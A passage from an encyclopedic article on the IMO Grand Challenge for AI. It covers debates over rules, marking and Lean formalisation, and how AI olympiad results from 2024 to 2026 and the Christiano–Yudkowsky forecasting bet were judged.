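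The challenge is meant to find out what an AI can do, and a proof of an easier problem does not show that the AI could have solved the real one, so there is good reason not to award seven points for it. The rule also gives entrants a strong incentive to check the text and report mistakes, even those that would help them.

It is harder to defend when the mistake made the problem more difficult, or even impossible to prove, because the AI would then score 0 without having had a fair chance. Myers's lists do not include a rerun, but since he requires entrants to finish their training before the IMO, the organisers could correct the statement and run the same system again with the same time limit.

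They also don't explain how entrants could review the text in time. The 2023 list calls for agreement on the statements before the competition, but the IMO keeps its problems confidential until both papers are over. The organisers would have to let reviewers see the problems in secret, or start the AI contest after the human one.

### Are four solutions "morally" gold?

On 28 June 2025 Furman argued in Jiang's thread that Google DeepMind's result the previous year was "morally" gold. Its systems had solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6, for 28 points. Furman wrote that any student who could do that would "definitely" get at least one mark on the other two problems, and that a language model's rambling output would too.

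Myers replied that team leaders are good at asking for marks for work that only vaguely resembles an item in the mark scheme, and that coordinators are skilled at turning down such requests. AI researchers might argue in the same way for output from their system that deserves no marks. On problems 3 and 6, usually the hardest of each day, the most obvious ideas may earn nothing.

The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024) include a contestant who solved four problems, scored 0 on problems 3 and 6, and won silver with 28 points, so four solutions do not guarantee another mark. But three of that contestant's teammates earned 2 or 4 marks on problem 3 without solving it. Google DeepMind's systems failed to solve problem 3 and problem 5, which is about a snail. Chen, writing as vEnhance (2025), recalls in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that most scripts on problem 5 scored 0, 1 or 7,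 and that the single mark usually came from an idea needed in the easier case. A student with the systems' four solutions would have had a reasonable chance of gold, but Furman was wrong to call it certain.

The lack of partial credit also affects nearly complete solutions. In a thread that Renshaw opened in *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (2023), Myers recalled that problem 2 of IMO 2002 asked contestants to show that a point was the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle. They could lose one mark for not ruling out a similar point outside the triangle. A Lean proof with the same gap would score 0 instead of 6.

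### Marking proofs in ordinary language

Renshaw's thread was about a new $10 million prize for an AI that reads and answers olympiad problems in ordinary language. Buzzard preferred this approach because it avoids the difficulty of stating "determine" problems in Lean. But it brings back human marking, which raises the problem of who marks the work and how much they have to read.

Myers had discussed the prize with its sponsor, the trading firm XTX Markets, and proposed a limit on the length of solutions. A claimed proof of 1,000 pages may have a place in mathematics, but no contestant could write one in four and a half hours. Olšák pointed out that the IMO accepts a correct solution of any length, so the rules would have to define what was too long. Myers did not want to exclude every tedious solution. Contestants occasionally write 20 pages of algebra by hand, and coordinators have to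 read them. For AI solutions, the organisers could pay the coordinators, who might also use computer algebra to check the calculations.

In the 2025 exchange with Furman, Myers described a fuller protocol. Coordinators who had marked human scripts on a problem at that year's IMO would also mark the AI's work on it. An AI that made several attempts would have to choose for itself which to submit, within a length limit like the one a human faces. Otherwise the developers could generate 100 attempts and pick the best, which would make their own mathematical judgment part of the entry. A formal system needs this rule less because it can use Lean to discard failed attempts.

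The protocol conflicts with Myers's demand for public marking criteria, because the IMO's mark schemes are secret. Myers had noticed this in January 2023 and said that a natural-language entry would at least need an independent assessment by a coordinator for that problem. Rute thought the demand could be met in spirit, and did not want the challenge to reject a solution just because it was written in natural language.

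Rute later asked whether MathArena, a project that tests AI models on recent competitions, had marked the models' solutions to the US olympiad fairly. Myers did not know the mark schemes for that contest, but assumed that a proper comparison with human scores requires the same schemes that coordinators use for human scripts. Writing about two weeks before IMO 2025, he said that any developer who wanted such a comparison there would have needed to approach the organisers well in advance.

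## Judging the AI attempts since 2024

Google DeepMind announced a silver-level score on the 2024 olympiad, and several companies have since reported gold. The scores are hard to compare without knowing who wrote the problem statements, who found the answers, how long the system ran and who marked the work.

### Google DeepMind in 2024

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6 in Lean. Its AlphaGeometry 2, which has its own input language for geometry, solved problem 4 in 19 seconds, according to Buzzard in Wieser's thread on the results. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and Myers, who had just chaired the Problem Selection Committee, marked the solutions, according to the company's announcement. The two systems scored 28 points in total, one short of gold. Under the 2019 rules, the geometry solution would not count because it was not in Lean, so the total would be 21.

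The team translated the problems into Lean by hand but left the answers blank. All three problems that AlphaProof solved require the solver to find an answer, and Heather Macbeth, another Lean contributor, asked whether AlphaProof had solved the "easy mode" version. Buzzard said it had not and added, "Otherwise I would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

Rute later explained the method after watching a talk by David Silver of Google DeepMind. Gemini, the company's general language model, proposed answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers with a certain property, and the correct answer is the even integers. AlphaProof could usually disprove a wrong guess quickly, which left more time for the plausible ones.

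The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Buzzard questioned the medal claim for this reason, saying the students would have solved far more with that much time. Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, joked that a medallist probably also had to be human and under 20.

AlphaProof also continued to train during the contest. It generated variations of a problem, tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from the results until it could solve the original. This breaks Myers's 2023 condition that all training must end before the IMO, although practising on variations it generated itself does not give a system anyone else's solution. Training during the contest also makes the time limit more important, because every extra day allows more training as well as a longer search.

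Some of the proofs were very strange. The proof for problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12, written as (10)+2. The whole argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Floris van Doorn thought a human contestant would probably get full marks for this proof, because IMO markers forgive nonsense if the correct argument is also there. Myers suggested that the useless steps might give the AI extra time to "think" before a difficult step, in which case they would be worth studying.

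Myers thought there was still plenty to do after AlphaProof. Researchers could try to score higher than silver, build open-source systems, work within limits on time and computing power, and treat geometry like everything else. Most of these goals were already in the 2019 rules. When the paper on AlphaGeometry 2 came out in February 2025, Myers argued against extending the system's special language to more and more kinds of problem. He thought it would be more natural for AlphaProof to call on AlphaGeometry whenever a problem had a geometrical part.

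Myers also regretted that AI researchers rarely publish negative results. Google DeepMind had Lean statements of problems 3 and 5, which AlphaProof failed to solve, but did not release them. Wieser doubted they would add anything to the versions by Myers and Renshaw. Myers went on to write full Lean solutions to both problems by December 2024, and found no mistakes in the problem 5 statement while doing so.

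Myers's lists require teams to declare their entry publicly beforehand, but the team did not. Oliver Nash, a former member, recalled in Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) that they had promised to share nothing until the competition was over. The company published the proofs at once, but a paper describing AlphaProof did not appear until November 2025.

### Lean entrants in 2025

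Well before IMO 2025, Buzzard emailed the organisers to suggest an official Lean translation of the problems, but they did not reply. In late June, Myers knew of no plan for a shared version. Someone at the IMO was apparently considering a Lean contest, though. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a formal version about two months earlier. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

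Myers's unofficial Lean statements appeared on 16 July. All five non-geometry problems asked for an answer, so a team that supplied the answers by hand would have made all five easier. Myers had warned that Lean entrants should share a common version, but this did not apply to systems that use Lean only internally and answer in ordinary language. If their developers submitted a paper, he thought the referees should ask how the Lean component performs on independently written statements.

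Rute doubted that Numina, the only team that had publicly said it would take part, would use Myers's versions. When a newcomer, Oktai Tatanov, asked what a winning system had to do, Rute replied, "There aren't exactly rules here". He nevertheless thought AlphaProof had set a standard, and that people would quickly criticise any system that did not find its own answers. Few teams building provers had tried to meet that standard. Tatanov had noticed that PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, had separate leaderboards for systems given the answer and systems not given it, and that the second was empty.

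Two companies, Harmonic and ByteDance, reported results in Lean. Harmonic said its system had solved five of the six problems. ByteDance reported 30 points, a silver-level score, for four complete solutions and part of a fifth. One of the four was the geometry problem, which a separate program, Seed-Geometry, solved in its own language instead of Lean. The 2019 rules would have excluded that solution and the partial credit, leaving 21 points.

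Each company wrote its own Lean statements. Myers asked both why they had not arranged for the IMO to provide them, and what they had done to agree on a common version with other teams. He also asked them to publish their statements of problem 6, which neither system had solved. Without those statements, outsiders cannot tell whether the systems failed because the problem was difficult or because the translation was awkward or wrong.

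### Gold-level scores in ordinary language

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Each solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35, the gold threshold. Neither used Lean, other tools or the internet, and both kept to the contest's time limit. But Junyan Xu pointed out in Jiang's thread that neither company disclosed how much computing power it had used.

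The models' preparation is also hard to compare with a student's. Google DeepMind gave Gemini general hints on how to approach IMO problems and access to a collection of good solutions to math problems. If Gemini could consult this collection during the test, it had an advantage over contestants, who aren't allowed to bring books. Brown said that OpenAI had trained its model on carefully chosen mathematical data but the model did not look anything up during the test.

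OpenAI arranged its own marking. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score, according to the announcement quoted by Willison. Myers's protocol requires grading by that year's coordinators, which these medallists were not. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records Brown's statement that such proofs take experts hours to grade, whereas the 2019 page allows a human judge ten minutes. One reader in Jiang's thread could not understand OpenAI's terse proofs and feared that the score depended on a charitable marker. Jiang skimmed some of them and found them clear, but did not check the mathematics. OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone who doubted the score could look for mistakes.

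Google DeepMind had a better claim than OpenAI to independent marking. It had officially entered the competition and OpenAI had not, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said that the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow" (Dawn, 2025).

But an Australian volunteer who graded at IMO 2025 objected to companies describing their results as "officially graded". The volunteer wrote that asking a couple of coordinators to check some solutions is very different from having them graded through channels that all the responsible officials endorse. At the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of one AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to grade its model's solutions on the spot. Dolinar's confirmation makes this objection weaker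 against Google DeepMind than against a company that found its own graders.

In their closing statement on 19 July, the organisers said that AI companies had privately tested closed-source models on the problems. Dolinar added that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used, whether humans were involved and whether the results were reproducible. It could say only that a correct proof is valid, whoever or whatever produces it. The IMO could therefore confirm that Gemini's five solutions were correct, but not that Gemini had worked under the same conditions as a contestant.

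Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist and Fields medallist, similarly said that what an AI can do depends on how people test it, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. The private testing also lacked the public declaration that Myers wanted. In June, Buzzard had worried that nobody knew who was taking part or who would stay silent after a poor result.

The scores may have been weak evidence of progress even if everyone accepted them. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while problem 6 was much harder than anything an AI had solved. A gold-level score on that year's IMO therefore did not require any new ability.

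### The argument over OpenAI's announcement

On 28 June 2025 Myers predicted that AI teams in a hurry might announce results while many of the people who could comment were busy at the IMO or travelling home from Australia. OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

A few hours later Myers wrote in Jiang's thread that he had spoken at the party with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General. She was happy for him to report a general feeling among the Jury and coordinators that it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so close to the IMO, when the attention should be on the students. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers stressed that he was not speaking for the IMO or its Board, and he had not had a chance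 to discuss the matter with Dolinar.

Myers also believed that OpenAI was not among the companies cooperating with the IMO, and that none of the 91 coordinators had assessed its solutions. Myers did not attribute this belief to van Huffel. It is consistent with OpenAI's own account of its marking.

Two hours later Myers added harsher criticism, writing that AI companies commonly feel entitled to take whatever they can get, without concern for courtesy or the effects on others. At the olympiad itself, for example, programs collecting web data for AI had apparently overloaded the system that coordinators used to enter scores, and the organisers had to take down the public live scoreboard.

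The first message spread more widely than the second. Mikhail Samin posted a screenshot of it on X, and Mashable (2025) described the whole story as hearsay because Myers had not publicly confirmed that the screenshot was genuine. The original message is in the Lean community's public archive under Myers's name.

Brown replied that OpenAI had not been in touch with the IMO, except that he had told one organiser about the announcement beforehand. The organiser had asked him to wait until after the closing ceremony, and OpenAI did so. In a later reply he described the organiser as a member of the IMO Board and said nobody had asked the company to wait longer.

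The companies that took part received a different request. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, Harmonic said the Board had asked it and the other participants to hold their results until 28 July. OpenAI was not a participant, so Brown's account could still be true. OpenAI seems to have offended people at the IMO without breaking an agreement with them.

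Google DeepMind brought its announcement forward to 21 July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had permission and had respected the Board's original request, unlike a company that announced on the day of the ceremony. But Google DeepMind's announcement also came much sooner than the coordinators wanted, two days after the ceremony instead of a week.

### Full marks in 2026

A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, each reported that their AI had scored the maximum 42 points at IMO 2026 in Shanghai, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

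The conditions were closer to what Myers had asked for. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers did the grading. The delay also leaves time to agree on a Lean translation without breaking the exam's secrecy, although AFP does not mention an official one.

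Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all four. His results are weaker evidence than those graded by the IMO, because he gave the models the problems himself after the contest.

Myers continued to ask about human involvement when AI systems attempted other competitions. In January 2026 Numina reported results on the Putnam competition for university students in North America. The team had used different computing budgets for different problems and a special method for one of them. Myers asked whether the AI had made these choices itself, given only the problems, or whether people had made them. A time limit alone would not rule out such human help, because a person who knows which problem is difficult can help a system by deciding how much computation to spend on it.

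### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

The challenge's rules also mattered to people who had made predictions about it. In 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI would win IMO gold. Christiano (2022) set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to win gold at an IMO from 2022 to 2025, exist before that olympiad, and follow the Grand Challenge's time limits and similar conditions. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

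Yudkowsky objected to the rule that the system be released as open source before the IMO, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could hide a real technical achievement. He therefore estimated how likely the ability was to exist by the end of 2025.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting for credit as forecasters, not for money. Suppose Christiano's probability of a gold medal was 8% and Yudkowsky's was 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two. If it did not, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

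Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with exceptions such as when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024. AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 that year would therefore not have counted, even if it had met the time limit. In 2025, none of the gold-level models solved problem 6.

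The forecasting site Manifold also had a market on the main question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It would resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano explained there that his condition about building the AI beforehand mirrored the Grand Challenge, and that only the 2025 olympiad still mattered. The market resolved to "yes" on 9 December 2025, with Christiano's confirmation.

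Another market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, used a different test. It would pay out if either the Grand Challenge's website or XTX Markets' AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize showed that an AI had won. Trading totaled about $1 million, and by the end a "yes" share sold for a tenth of a cent. Buzzard had joked in June that people might have "lots of money riding on my opinion" about whether someone had achieved the challenge. But the committee was inactive, and the challenge had no procedure for declaring a winner.

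### Has any system met the 2019 rules?

No system is known to have met all of the Grand Challenge's rules. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry fell short of gold, took too long and solved one problem outside Lean. The 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold within the time limit, but they did not write Lean proofs and were not open-source. Harmonic came closer, solving five problems in Lean, but its system was not open-source either. Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores in 2026, but AFP reports neither Lean proofs nor a public release of their systems before the contest.

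Under the looser conditions that Selsam described in 2021, however, Google DeepMind's model has a strong claim to have won the challenge in July 2025. Selsam was willing to give up the open-source rule if necessary and expected the committee to accept a win in ordinary language.
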